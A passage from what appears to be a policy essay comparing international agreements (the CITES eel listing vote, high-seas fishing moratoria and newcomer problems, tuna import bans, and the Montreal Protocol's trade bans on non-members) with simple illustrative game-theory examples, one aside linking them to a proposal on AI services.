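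The European Union and Panama asked the same conference to put every eel of the genus *Anguilla* in Appendix II. Every shipment across a border would have needed CITES papers, but the proposal would not have banned the trade. It would have taken effect after 18 months instead of 90 days, to give governments time to prepare.

Its supporters relied on the look-alike rule. According to the proposal, quoted in AgNavigator's *Eels on edge* (2025), several species are "frequently mixed within shipments" and customs officers cannot routinely identify them. Britain, Israel and Monaco spoke in favour.

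Japan, which eats more eel than any other country and imports two-thirds of its supply, led the opposition. Its representative called the proposal "not supported by science", since both the FAO and the CITES secretariat had concluded that the Japanese and American eels did not meet the criteria for population decline, according to AgTechNavigator's *‘Not supported by science’* (2025). Other opponents mentioned fishers' livelihoods and the difficulty of enforcement.

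The point about population decline does not rebut the look-alike argument, because a species can be listed as a look-alike without being in decline. A cheap way of telling eels apart would rebut it, and opponents said one now exists. A laboratory at the conference bought eel sushi in Samarkand and identified it as American eel. Some delegates doubted that customs officers in poorer countries would get the equipment for this.

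Even a perfect test for smuggled European fry labelled as American would not stop farmers from buying genuine American fry because European ones had become unavailable. The Sustainable Eel Group, which supported the listing, argues that rules covering only the European eel continue to push demand onto other species, including tropical eels in countries with weaker enforcement.

In a secret ballot that Japan had requested, 35 parties voted for the proposal, 100 voted against it and eight abstained. The proposal needed 90 of the 135 votes cast for or against. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the final session reopened only two of the committee's decisions on listings, neither about eels.

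The parties did adopt a resolution on conserving eels and managing the trade. An earlier draft invited governments to report on how they were carrying it out, and China had wanted some provisions to distinguish European eels from other eels. The resolution may improve cooperation, but it does not require permits for American eels.

Other researchers wanted a stricter rule for fewer species. Miguel Clavero of Spain's Doñana Biological Station argued that the most threatened eels belonged in Appendix I, which would ban international commercial trade in them, according to the station's *The sufficiency of the international regulation under debate* (2025). *Eels uncertain impacts of proposed CITES listings* argues that such a ban would stop practically all commercial use of the European eel, but that European farms could then switch to American eels, as Asian farms already have. The ban might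 not save the European eel either, since fishing is only one of the threats to it.

The vote also shows a drawback of wide membership. Japan, China and most other countries that catch, farm or eat eels belong to CITES, so they have to enforce its rules, but they also vote on which species those rules cover. If Japan had not been a member, it could have attended the conference and spoken but not voted.

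### Trade before a ban begins

Because members have to circulate proposals months in advance, traders know what may soon become illegal. *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?* (Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues, 2007) found that legal trade can rise when members plan to move a species to a more restrictive appendix. It concluded that last-minute bans can increase trade and recommended managing the trade earlier instead.

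The rules leave plenty of time for this. Proposals are due 150 days before a conference and listings normally take effect 90 days after it, which gives traders at least 240 days plus the length of the meeting. For the Samarkand conference, proposals were due by 27 June 2025 and the normal starting date was 5 March 2026, so traders had at least 251 days. The parties chose a longer delay for a few species. Several water frogs will not enter Appendix II until 5 June 2027, according to *CoP20 species changes* (2026), published by the Dutch government agency RVO, which gives importers almost two years from the proposal deadline.

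Traders gain from acting early even if they do not sell at once. CITES does not restrict the sale of an animal or a log within the importing country, although national law may. For a previously unlisted species, the convention also lets owners export specimens they acquired before the rules applied, if an official certifies the date of acquisition.

A rush to export before a ban can cancel out some of the ban's benefit. Suppose traders normally export 100 tortoises a month and double this for the eight months before a ban, taking 800 extra animals from the wild. If smugglers export 40 a month after the ban, it saves 60 a month and takes more than 13 months to make up for the rush. A small population might not last that long, though the rush would matter much less for a species with hundreds of thousands of animals left.

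The evidence for a rush comes from permits, which record only legal trade. Permit records can show that exports rose after a ban was proposed, but not that the proposal caused the entire rise, because governments tend to propose bans when trade is already growing. The records also can't show whether total trade fell once the ban began, since some of it may have continued without permits. The UN Environment Programme's estimates of the illegal wildlife trade, excluding timber and fish, range so widely, from $7 billion to $23 billion a year, that a large shift from legal to illegal trade could go unnoticed.

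### When one large importer closes its market

CITES lets its parties adopt stricter rules, including for species it does not list. In 2005 the EU stopped importing wild-caught birds, at first as a precaution against avian influenza. The ban applied whether or not a bird's species was listed, so a European importer could not switch from a listed parrot to an unlisted finch. But it bound only buyers in the EU, so exporters could look for customers elsewhere.

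*The international wild bird trade* (2006) criticised a campaign for a blanket ban of this kind because it had not made clear whether the problem was illegal trade or legal trade at unsustainable levels. The distinction matters because an import ban ends legal trade directly but stops smugglers only if customs officers catch them. The article also questioned the campaign's claim that there was no evidence that people harvested wild birds sustainably or protected habitat because of the income.

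A fall in Europe's recorded imports after 2005 would not by itself show that fewer birds were taken from the wild, because the ban required that fall. Imports in the rest of the world are a more useful comparison, since they would rise if exporters found other customers. Permit records could show such a rise for species that CITES lists, but they would miss smuggled birds and most unlisted species. Avian influenza also complicates the comparison, because other governments restricted bird imports at about the same time and some buyers may have lost interest in wild birds regardless of the law.

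## Fishing moratoria on the high seas and the problem of new entrants

High-seas fishing is a better test of the problem of new entrants than whaling or CITES, because few new countries had a commercial reason to start whaling and few countries remain outside CITES. The high seas begin where coastal states' fishing zones end, up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and any country may fish there. If the present fleets hold back, they leave fish for newcomers, and the longer they hold back, the more fish there are to catch.

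The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires countries that fish the same stock to cooperate in conserving it, but does not require them to reach an agreement. Where they do agree, a regional fisheries organisation usually sets catch limits for its members. According to FAO's *The conservation and management of highly migratory and straddling fish stocks*, if a boat from a non-member country ignores those limits, its fishing is "unregulated" rather than illegal, and before 1995 it was very unclear what members could do about it.

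Such boats helped bring the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) close to paralysis by 1995. Australia, Japan and New Zealand set up a commission for southern bluefin tuna in 1994, and it did well at first. Then fleets from other countries began catching the same fish, which was one of several reasons the commission nearly broke down.

### When a newcomer obeys the rules

The economists Veijo Kaitala and Gordon Munro showed in 1997 that a newcomer can do as much damage by joining an agreement as by ignoring it. FAO illustrates their argument with four countries that spend seven years rebuilding an overfished stock. In the eighth year a fifth country applies to join. It accepts all the rules but wants an equal share of the catch, although it gave up nothing during the recovery.

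Here is the same case with invented numbers. The rebuilt stock will yield profits of 100, spread evenly over ten years. To rebuild it, each of the four founders must give up 22 in profits from fishing as before. If nobody else joins, each founder gets 25, more than the 22 it gave up, so rebuilding pays. If a fifth country takes an equal share, each founder gets only 20. The founders would then do better to continue overfishing, so there would be no rebuilt stock for the newcomer to share.

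With n founders, k newcomers, a rebuilt stock worth V and a sacrifice of s per founder, rebuilding pays only if

V / (n + k) > s

The founders may abandon the recovery because they expect a newcomer, even if none exists yet. In the example, they will do so if they think the chance of a newcomer is above 60%.

The founders can avoid this by changing the terms of entry. The table shows what each country would get if the founders went ahead.

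| Terms for the newcomer | Each founder gets | Newcomer gets | Is rebuilding worth 22 to a founder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free equal share at once | 20 | 20 | No |
| Free equal share after five years | 22.5 | 10 | Yes |
| Equal share at once, for a payment of 10 | 22.5 | 10 | Yes |
| A fixed 5% of the catch | 23.75 | 5 | Yes |
| No entry, and the newcomer stays away | 25 | 0 | Yes |
| No entry, but the newcomer fishes anyway and takes 20 | 20 | 20 | No |

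A waiting period has to be longer if the founders expect more newcomers. It needs to last just over four years for one newcomer and almost six and a half years for two.

Selling quota works better when there are many newcomers. If every newcomer pays the full value of its share, each founder ends up with 25 however many join. A newcomer would still want to buy if it could catch the fish more cheaply than the sellers. Experts at a consultation that Norway held with FAO thought quota sales would ease the problem of new entrants.

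The founders gain the most from closed membership, but only if they can keep other boats away. In the example, rebuilding is no longer worthwhile once excluded boats take more than 12.

Fisheries organisations have mostly offered newcomers what is left over. In 1999 NAFO told prospective members that its stocks were "fully allocated" and that they could expect little beyond new fisheries and a small quota labelled "Others". The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission drafted a similar policy, though a country that had cooperated before joining could keep part of its existing quota.

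These terms do not help if the newcomer insists on being a founder. The Dutch legal expert Erik Molenaar argues that countries that have never fished a stock but want to may have a right to help set up the organisation. Such a country could join on the first day, lose nothing during the seven years because it had no boats there, and then take its share.

Pedro Pintassilgo and Marko Lindroos later examined how many countries an agreement can keep as members when it cannot stop outsiders from fishing and can only persuade them to join. They found that the number is often no more than two, because in a larger group each country can gain by leaving and catching the fish that the others have spared.

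### The objection from countries that arrive late

All these remedies favour the countries that fished first. A developing country that is only now building a long-distance fleet has no record of past catches, so it may not qualify as a founder. If it joins later, it gets a very small quota or must buy quota, which it may be unable to afford. FAO saw no obvious solution.

Latecomers have a good case, since the founders' sacrifice partly repairs damage their own fleets did. A country that never overfished the stock gets less of it than the countries that depleted it. The founders can reply that nobody will rebuild a stock without a return, and that an equal share of a ruined fishery is worth little. In the example, the founders need 88 between them to make the recovery worthwhile, which leaves 12 they could give to latecomers. The dispute over fairness is about how to divide that 12. If latecomers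 got more, the founders would not rebuild the stock, and everyone would lose the recovery.

ANCORS's *Info paper on terminologies used in fisheries allocation discussions* (2022) notes that catch shares are supposed to be equitable, but that international law contains very little guidance on which interests count or how to weigh them. It also cites a view that unfair allocation is among the biggest threats to the stability of fisheries agreements. A country that thinks its share is unfair has less reason to join an agreement and more reason to fish outside its rules.

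### Three moratoria compared

Governments have halted fishing on the high seas under several different kinds of agreement. The table compares three of them.

| | Large driftnets | Central Bering Sea pollock | Central Arctic Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | End of 1992 | December 1995 | June 2021 |
| Parties | None, since it is a UN resolution addressed to all countries | China, Japan, Poland, Russia, South Korea, United States | Canada, China, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), the EU, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea, United States |
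| How others join | They are already included | By unanimous invitation | By invitation, if they have a "real interest" |
| Duty towards outsiders | All countries should help to prevent driftnet fishing | Deter harmful fishing and stop members' boats from changing flags to escape the rules | Encourage outsiders to follow the rules and deter boats that undermine them |
| Duration | No end date | No end date, but fishing can resume if the stock recovers | 16 years, then five-year extensions unless a member objects |
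| Notice to leave | None needed | 12 months, after the first three years | Six months |
| Outcome | Most large fleets stopped, but some illegal use continued | The stock did not recover | No commercial fishery when it began |

### Driftnets: a rule for everyone

A large driftnet hangs in the open sea and is sometimes 48 kilometres long or more. It catches dolphins, seabirds and turtles along with fish. More than 1,000 boats used such nets when the UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic driftnet fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1989) recommended a moratorium by June 1992. The resolution let a region keep its nets if the countries concerned jointly showed, with sound statistics, that they could prevent unacceptable damage. It also recommended that fleets in the South Pacific stop using the nets by July 1991 and that driftnet fishing elsewhere stop expanding immediately.

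Some fleets expanded anyway. In its second resolution (1991), the UN General Assembly expressed concern about reports that driftnet fishing was growing on the high seas, including attempts to move into the Indian Ocean. It dropped the regional exception and called on countries to halve their driftnet fishing by June 1992 and stop by the end of that year. Scientific reviews had not shown that countries could fully prevent the damage, and the Assembly treated this as a reason to end the fishing.

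The Assembly addressed both resolutions to "all members of the international community", so no country could claim that the moratorium was meant only for others. The wording also suited Taiwan, which had a large driftnet fleet but no seat at the UN. This broad coverage came without legal force, because General Assembly resolutions do not in themselves create binding obligations, as Salem Press' *Great Events from History* notes. The United States, which had lobbied hard for the moratorium, added some pressure with a 1992 law that allowed it to close its ports to driftnet boats and ban fish imports from countries that continued driftnet fishing.

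Fleets in the South Pacific complied with the moratorium ahead of schedule. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (1994) reports that by December 1994 the UN was recording "substantial progress" elsewhere. But this is weak evidence about new entrants, because the moratorium restricted only one type of net. Fleets could keep catching many of the same fish with hooks and lines, so they did not have to leave all of those fish to newcomers.

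### Pollock: closing the club after the collapse

The Doughnut Hole is a patch of high seas in the Bering Sea between the Russian and American fishing zones. Boats from the two coastal states and several distant countries fished it without a common limit, and FAO described the pollock there as "plundered" rather than merely overexploited. Six countries then signed the *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Pollock Resources* (1994). Under a simple minimum participation clause, it could take effect only once four of them, including both Russia and the United States, had ratified it.

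Under the convention, members try to agree on a catch limit each year. If they fail, one Russian and one American institution jointly estimate the size of the stock, and the limit is zero if the estimate is below 1.67 million tonnes. If the institutions lack the data, they use an American estimate for a smaller area and treat it as 60% of the total, so about a million tonnes there would be enough to reopen the fishery. A member therefore cannot restart fishing by blocking a decision, and the members do not have to renew the ban.

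A country can join the convention only if every existing member agrees, and it cannot buy a quota instead, because members may not transfer theirs. The convention also favours the coastal states, Russia and the United States, because it covers only the high seas and leaves them to decide how much pollock to catch in their own waters.

The members held annual conferences from 1996 and were still holding them in 2023, but NOAA Fisheries records that the stock has remained too small to allow a catch since the convention began. The closed membership has therefore hardly been tested, because a newcomer would have to cross an ocean for fish that the nearest fleets no longer find worth catching.

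### The Arctic: agreeing before anyone fishes

The central Arctic Ocean contains 2.8 million square kilometres of high seas, an area larger than the Mediterranean, as High North News' *Agreement is to Prevent Unregulated Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* (2021) notes. Ice used to make fishing there impossible. As it retreated, the five coastal states declared in 2015 that they would keep their own boats out, and acknowledged that other governments might be interested in the fish. They then negotiated a binding agreement with China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the EU. ArcticToday's *The International Agreement to Prevent Unregulated Fishing in the High Seas* (2021) describes how the coastal states deliberately brought in others with long-distance fleets, who were the most likely new entrants.

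The treaty text published by Fisheries and Oceans Canada forbids members to authorise commercial fishing in the area until a regional organisation or the members themselves adopt rules for it. In the meantime, members run a joint research programme to find out whether fish there could be caught sustainably. They may allow small exploratory fisheries under common rules, which were due by June 2024. The agreement could take effect only after all ten signatories ratified it, and ratification took two years and eight months.

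Acting early avoids much of the new-member problem. No country had to give up any catch, so the sacrifice s in the earlier condition was close to zero. Restraint would therefore still have been worthwhile for the members even if they later had to share the fish with a newcomer. Agreement would have been much harder if one of the members had already had a fleet there.

The difficulty may return if fish appear in large numbers. The members would then have to divide the catch, and they decide substantive matters by consensus. Any member can also block an extension when the first term ends in June 2037. A country outside the agreement could start fishing before then. The members have promised to deter boats that undermine the agreement, but only in ways that international law permits.

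### A fishery that newcomers did enter

None of these moratoria had to keep a determined newcomer away from valuable fish, but Australia and New Zealand faced newcomers on the South Tasman Rise, an underwater plateau south of Tasmania. In 1997 Australian boats found dense shoals there of orange roughy, a fish that can live for 150 years and recovers very slowly. In December the two governments agreed on a limit of 2,100 tonnes for the season starting in March 1998, with 80% for Australia. The agreement made no provision for third countries.

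The agreement ran into trouble even without new entrants. FAO reports that New Zealand's boats withdrew until March, but Australia's stayed and allegedly caught more than 2,000 tonnes before the season opened. The agreement lapsed after a year amid mutual accusations, and an informal one replaced it. In 1999/2000 New Zealand's fleet caught more than 1,600 tonnes, about four times its share, and the two countries together caught nearly 3,700 tonnes.

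That season, three South African-flagged boats and one Belize-flagged boat also arrived. They left under diplomatic pressure, but by one unverified account they had caught as much as 6,200 tonnes. This would bring the total to almost 10,000 tonnes, nearly five times the limit. Australia and New Zealand signed a longer agreement in 2000 that addressed outsiders. By 2001/02 the total catch was under 190 tonnes.

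The outsiders were only partly to blame, since the two partners had already broken their own limit. But four boats may have caught more in one season than two national fleets, so a few entrants can be enough to undo an agreement. Newcomers are no longer a threat to the fishery, mainly because so few fish are left.

### The rule of 1995: join or stay out

The Fish Stocks Agreement (United Nations, 1995), which took effect in 2001, covers stocks that cross between national waters and the high seas. It was meant to end newcomers' freedom to ignore existing fishing rules. Where a regional organisation has set rules for a stock, a country may authorise its boats to fish that stock only if it joins the organisation or agrees to apply its rules.

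In return, the organisation has to be open. Any country with a "real interest" in the fishery may join, and the terms must not discriminate against it. When the members decide what a newcomer may catch, they must consider, among other things:

- the state of the stock and how heavily boats already fish it,
- what the newcomer and the existing members have each contributed to conservation and research,
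- the needs of coastal communities that depend on the fish, and the interests of developing countries in the region.

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement lists considerations for deciding new members' fishing rights, including the state of the stock and the interests of developing states in the region, but does not rank them. NAFO and the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission relied mostly on the state of the stock, which justifies giving newcomers very little. A developing country would naturally put more weight on the interests of developing states.

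It does not define "real interest" either. The term could cover only countries already fishing, or it could also cover any country that wants to start. FAO records that the term had already caused controversy when governments negotiated a tuna convention for the western and central Pacific. Membership also costs money. For example, SPRFMO, the South Pacific's organisation, says it charges members a base fee plus amounts that depend on their wealth and catch.

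The agreement has a useful provision for participants that cannot join as states. It applies to "fishing entities", which in practice means Taiwan, and promises them benefits in proportion to their commitment to follow the rules. This let the drafters bring in a large fleet without settling Taiwan's status.

The main weakness is that a country outside both the Fish Stocks Agreement and the regional organisation can argue that it keeps its old freedom to fish. Some lawyers reply that parts of the agreement have become customary law, which binds everyone, but this depends on how widely governments accept those parts. Members therefore still need a way to pressure outsiders.

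### Import bans on bluefin tuna

In 1995 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) identified Belize, Honduras and Panama as countries whose boats were undermining its limits on bluefin tuna. In 1996 it recommended that its members stop importing Atlantic bluefin from all three. The American ban on imports from Belize and Honduras began in August 1997, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service (1997), while Panama had until January 1998 to change its practices.

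Panama responded quickly. In November 1997 it stopped registering boats to fish for bluefin in ICCAT's area, and it refused to sign the papers that importing countries required for the fish. It joined the commission in December 1998, less than a year after the ban took effect. ICCAT (1999) recommended lifting the ban after Panama had cut its register to 85 boats with international fishing licences, although there was still evidence that some Panamanian boats were undermining the rules.

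Honduras took longer. It joined in January 2000, and ICCAT (2001) recommended lifting its bans on bluefin and swordfish after the government sharply reduced the number of tuna boats on its register. Belize faced bans on bluefin, swordfish and bigeye tuna. It removed many boats from its register, passed new legislation and began monitoring its fleet. ICCAT (2002) agreed to lift the bans from January 2004 unless Belize failed to complete these reforms.

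These are good results for a measure aimed at governments. Until then, fisheries organisations had mostly tried to persuade flag-of-convenience countries to join. DeSombre (2005), in *Fishing under Flags of Convenience*, found that this had little success. Once the organisations began to shut these countries out of markets, some joined and others restrained their boats.

An import ban can lead an outsider that ignores the catch limits to join the agreement, and the new member can then ask for a share of the catch. This is an improvement, since a member has to report its catch and accept a limit, but the founders still have to find a share for it within the total allowed catch.

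### Where the boats went

Shipowners have used foreign flags to get round rules for centuries. *Flags for Sale* mentions British ships that used Spanish flags in the 16th century to avoid restrictions on trade with the West Indies. When Honduras or Belize removed a tuna boat from its register, the owner could scrap it, move it to another ocean or register it in a country that ICCAT had not yet sanctioned.

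ICCAT's later bans are consistent with boats changing flags. In 2000 it targeted bigeye tuna from Cambodia and St Vincent and the Grenadines, as well as from Belize and Honduras. By 2003 it had added Sierra Leone, Georgia and Bolivia. The list alone does not prove that the same boats were changing flags, since ICCAT was also covering more species. But Bolivia has no coast, so it is hard to see why it would have had an Atlantic tuna fleet unless foreign owners had brought one.

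Like a CITES suspension, an import ban puts little pressure on a country that has no trade to lose. Courthouse News reported that when the United States lifted its bans on Bolivian and Georgian bigeye after a 2011 recommendation, officials expected no effect on American traders because neither country had sold bigeye there before the bans. ICCAT's bans did not apply to the boat from Belize on the South Tasman Rise for a different reason. They covered only Atlantic fish, and the boat was catching orange roughy outside the Atlantic.

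### Papers, blacklists and ports

Other measures track the fish or the boat, which makes changing flags less useful. The commission that manages Antarctic waters, CCAMLR, requires a catch document for toothfish, an expensive species that restaurants often sell as Chilean sea bass. The document records who caught the fish and where, and the governments responsible for the boat and the port of landing must confirm it. Buyers in participating countries must refuse toothfish without this document.

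Outsiders get a lower price for fish sold without catch documents. According to *Trade Restrictions and RFMO Membership*, a presentation to the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, documented toothfish at first sold for twice as much as undocumented fish, and later for up to 40% more. Suppose toothfish costs $6 a kilogram to catch and sells for $10 with documents. If undocumented fish sells for half as much, an outsider loses $1 a kilogram. If the premium for documented fish is 40%, undocumented fish sells for about $7.14 and the outsider makes $1.14. A smaller premium might therefore bring illegal boats back, even though documented fish still earns more.

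The presentation also reports that toothfish catches fell, that Namibia and Vanuatu joined CCAMLR, and that Belize began to cooperate. China, Mauritius and the Seychelles cooperated with the catch documents without joining. These changes followed the scheme, but fewer toothfish or more patrols could also have reduced catches, so the scheme may be only partly responsible.

Trade law is less of an obstacle than members might fear. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid discrimination between like products, and panels have often ruled against environmental trade restrictions. But those rulings also indicate which kinds of restriction are acceptable, and the WTO secretariat has described the ICCAT and CCAMLR measures as appropriate. The secretariat's opinion would not bind a panel if a country challenged the measures.

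Blacklists cover individual boats. *Atlantic Highly Migratory Species; Atlantic Trade Restrictive Measures*, a 2004 rule from the US National Marine Fisheries Service, barred imports of fish from boats on ICCAT's list of offenders, whatever flag they flew. A blacklist is fairer than a ban on a whole country because it spares boats with the same flag that haven't broken the rules. It works only if officials can recognise a boat after its owner has repainted and renamed it, so many lists also include the hull's permanent number.

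Ports provide another check, since a fishing boat eventually needs fuel, repairs and somewhere to unload. An FAO treaty that took effect in 2016 requires its members to refuse entry or port services to foreign boats when there is good evidence that they fished illegally. A boat can avoid these controls by using a laxer port nearby or transferring its catch to a cargo ship at sea.

These measures have made it harder for outsiders to operate, but outsiders can still evade them. The campaign group EJF (2021) found that illegal operators still run little risk of detection, because authorities struggle to trace a boat's history or find its real owner. No official list exists of the countries that sell their flags to fishing boats. According to the presentation on toothfish, trade restrictions have a similar weakness because there is "always another flag, market".

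## The Montreal Protocol: banning trade with countries outside

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, adopted in September 1987, was intended to leave countries outside it with hardly anyone to trade with. It phases out listed chemicals in steps rather than imposing a moratorium. Members started with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Its drafters worried, as the drafters of a pause do, that factories would move to countries that had not joined.

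According to the treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1990), members had to keep their consumption of CFCs at or below its 1986 level from July 1989, and later had to halve it. Governments then tightened the schedule several times, and by 2010 the phase-out covered nearly all uses of CFCs worldwide.

"Consumption" means production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes and exports 30 consumes 70. From 1993, members could no longer deduct exports to outsiders (treaty text in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). If the 30 tonnes went to an outsider, the country's consumption was 100. A company's exports to outsiders therefore counted against its own country's allowance.

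### What Article 4 forbids

Article 4 contains the rules on trade with countries outside the treaty. The table compares the original wording, from the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, with the current wording. The Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, publishes both.

| Trade with outsiders | 1987 version | Present version |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chemicals | Banned within a year of the treaty's start | Banned, with a starting date for each group of chemicals |
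| Selling the chemicals | Banned from 1993, but only for developing members | Banned for all members |
| Buying products that contain them | Banned once members agree on a list of products | The same, for the older groups of chemicals |
| Buying products made with them | Members to decide within five years whether a ban is feasible | Still in the text, but never applied |
| Selling technology to make or use them | Members must discourage it and give no new subsidies for it | The same |

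The original export ban applied only to developing members because they had the most room to expand production. Without it, a company could have built a factory in a developing member country to supply countries outside the protocol. Industrial countries could still export, but those exports now counted as their own consumption. Members later extended the ban to every member.

The rule on products stops a country outside the protocol from making goods with cheap CFCs and selling them to members. The list of covered products includes refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers. A member that objects to the list does not have to enforce it.

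Products made with CFCs but not containing them were harder to ban. Electronics factories, for example, used one CFC to clean circuit boards, and none remained on the finished boards for customs officers to find. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* records that in 1993 the parties concluded a ban on such products was "not feasible" at that stage and asked their technical experts to keep reviewing the question. The import bans in MIRI's proposal would have a similar gap, because they would cover an outsider's AI services but not ordinary goods designed with a forbidden model.

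A country can avoid the bans without joining if it submits data on its chemicals and a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and trade rules. This makes the bans easier to defend, because they penalise a country for what it does rather than for failing to sign. As under CITES, an outsider that complies takes on the burdens of membership without getting a vote.

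### The minimum participation clause and help for poorer countries

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*, the treaty could take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven countries or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. Otherwise it would take effect 90 days after both conditions were met. A few large consumers could therefore block the treaty by delaying ratification, even if eleven small countries had joined. But early members knew that they would not have to cut production while most of the market remained outside. LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* says the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, so enough countries joined in time.

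Developing countries used few CFCs but expected to use many more as people bought refrigerators. The treaty let them delay the cuts for ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person. A country of 100 million people could therefore consume up to 30,000 tonnes a year and keep the delay. The loophole was large but temporary, and the country still had to accept the trade rules and report its figures during the delay.

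China and India wanted money as well as the delay. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to set up a fund to cover developing members' extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. The fund still operates, and for the latest round of cuts it has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries, an average of about $1.9 million per country, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

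### Barrett's tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade bans drew countries into the treaty. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett 2009) presents the Protocol as a success that combined credible sanctions with well-designed enforcement. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, an article by Barrett and others that New Zealand's Institute of Directors republished, describes the mechanism as positive feedback, in which each country that joins increases the pressure on those still outside. Its second example is the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships. More than 99% of oil now travels in ships that meet MARPOL standards.

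Here is a simple version with invented numbers. There are 101 identical countries. Phasing out CFCs costs each country 4, after subtracting the benefit to its own people. Trade in the affected goods is worth 0.1 with each partner, and members and outsiders cannot trade with each other. If n of the other 100 countries have joined, it pays to join when

0.1 × n − 0.1 × (100 − n) > 4

which is true when n is above 70.

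| Other countries that have joined | Trade if it joins | Trade if it stays out | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −14 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | −4 |
| 70 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 80 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A country does better inside the agreement only if more than 70 others are members. Below that number, members leave and the agreement collapses, while above it, outsiders join until every country is a member. Without the trade ban, joining would always leave a country worse off by 4.

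A minimum participation clause helps if it requires enough members to pass the tipping point. A clause requiring two-thirds of these countries would start the agreement with 68 members, and an outsider would still lose 0.4 by joining. Payments can work together with the trade ban to change this. If a fund paid half of each country's costs, the tipping point would fall to 60, and the same outsider would gain 1.6. The ban also has to affect enough trade. If trade with each partner were worth only 0.03, a country could gain at most 3 from joining, less than the cost of 4, so it would stay out however many others joined.

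Members must also be willing to carry out the threat. Refusing to buy CFCs from outsiders cost members little, and it protected their own chemical companies from cheaper competitors. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy in a climate treaty. Nearly every product takes energy to make, so a country that punished outsiders this way could badly damage its own economy.

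Thomas Eichner and Rüdiger Pethig are more sceptical. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (2015), they modelled countries that trade fuel and found that an embargo on outsiders could hold together a global agreement that would otherwise collapse. Under other assumptions, however, the embargo was unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. Much depended on how far the countries differed, whereas the example above assumes they are identical.

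### Whether trade bans explain who joined

The order in which countries joined fits Barrett's account fairly well. Enough large consumers had ratified by the start of 1989, and the import ban followed a year later. China joined in June 1991, South Korea in February 1992 and India in June 1992. Every country in the UN had joined by 2009.

But the fund also came before all three of those dates. China and India had big home markets and their own CFC factories, so losing foreign trade would have hurt them less than it would a small exporter. The extra $80 million suggests donors thought the threat would not be enough to bring them in. South Korea depended much more on exports, including cars and refrigerators, so it is more likely to have joined to keep its customers.

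Cheap substitutes would have made the treaty popular even without trade bans. In the example, if new chemicals cut the net cost of the phase-out from 4 to below zero, every country would stop using CFCs regardless of what the others did. Chemical companies developed substitutes quickly once they expected a phase-out, though the treaty gave them a reason to. The benefits were also unusually large. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* notes that the treaty gets credit for preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer.

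The small number of producers helped too. A few chemical companies, mostly based in countries that joined early, made most of the world's CFCs. Those countries could regulate them under ordinary domestic law, and a country outside the protocol that wanted a modern factory had few other companies to ask.

Later amendments allow a slightly better test, since each country had to decide again whether to accept controls on new chemicals. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries that liberalised trade tended to ratify the amendments faster. Barrett's theory would predict this if more trade gave them more to lose, but governments that sign trade agreements may also be more willing to sign treaties in general. The trade bans probably brought in some exporters sooner, but they operated alongside the fund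 and the new substitutes almost from the beginning, so the record cannot show how many countries would have joined without the bans.

### From eight substances to whole families

The first list covered only five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Members measured each one by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage that a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-113 has a potential of 0.8, so a country could replace 100 tonnes of CFC-11 with 125 tonnes of CFC-113 without changing its total. This weighting counted a switch to a milder chemical within the same group as progress, but it did not apply to chemicals outside the list.

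Governments have amended the treaty five times. Four of the amendments added chemicals, and the other, in 1997, required members to license imports and exports.

| Agreed in | Chemicals added | Ban on imports from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Five CFCs and three halons | From 1990 |
| 1990, London | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | Within a year of the trade rule taking effect |
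| 1992, Copenhagen | Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), hydrobromofluorocarbons, methyl bromide | HCFCs from 2004, the others within a year of their trade rules taking effect |
| 1999, Beijing | Bromochloromethane | Within a year of the trade rule taking effect |
| 2016, Kigali | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | From 2033 |

Adding a chemical to the protocol did not automatically restrict trade in it. The parties added HCFCs in 1992, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/20* shows that a year later they were asking experts whether to extend the trade bans to HCFCs. Members could buy HCFCs from outsiders until 2004. The rules on finished products still don't cover HCFCs or HFCs, so an outsider can sell members an air conditioner filled with either.

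Article 4 treats a country as an outsider for any substance whose limits it has not accepted, even if it belongs to the original treaty. An official note from the Global Atmosphere Division explained that countries failing to ratify the London Amendment in time would face a trade ban on the chemicals it added. Each amendment therefore renewed the pressure to join. For chemicals already on the list, the parties can speed up the cuts by a vote that binds every member, and the treaty allows no reservations. A country that disliked a faster schedule could not exempt itself the way Norway exempted itself from the whaling moratorium, and would have had to leave the treaty and face the trade bans.

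### When the replacement is also a problem

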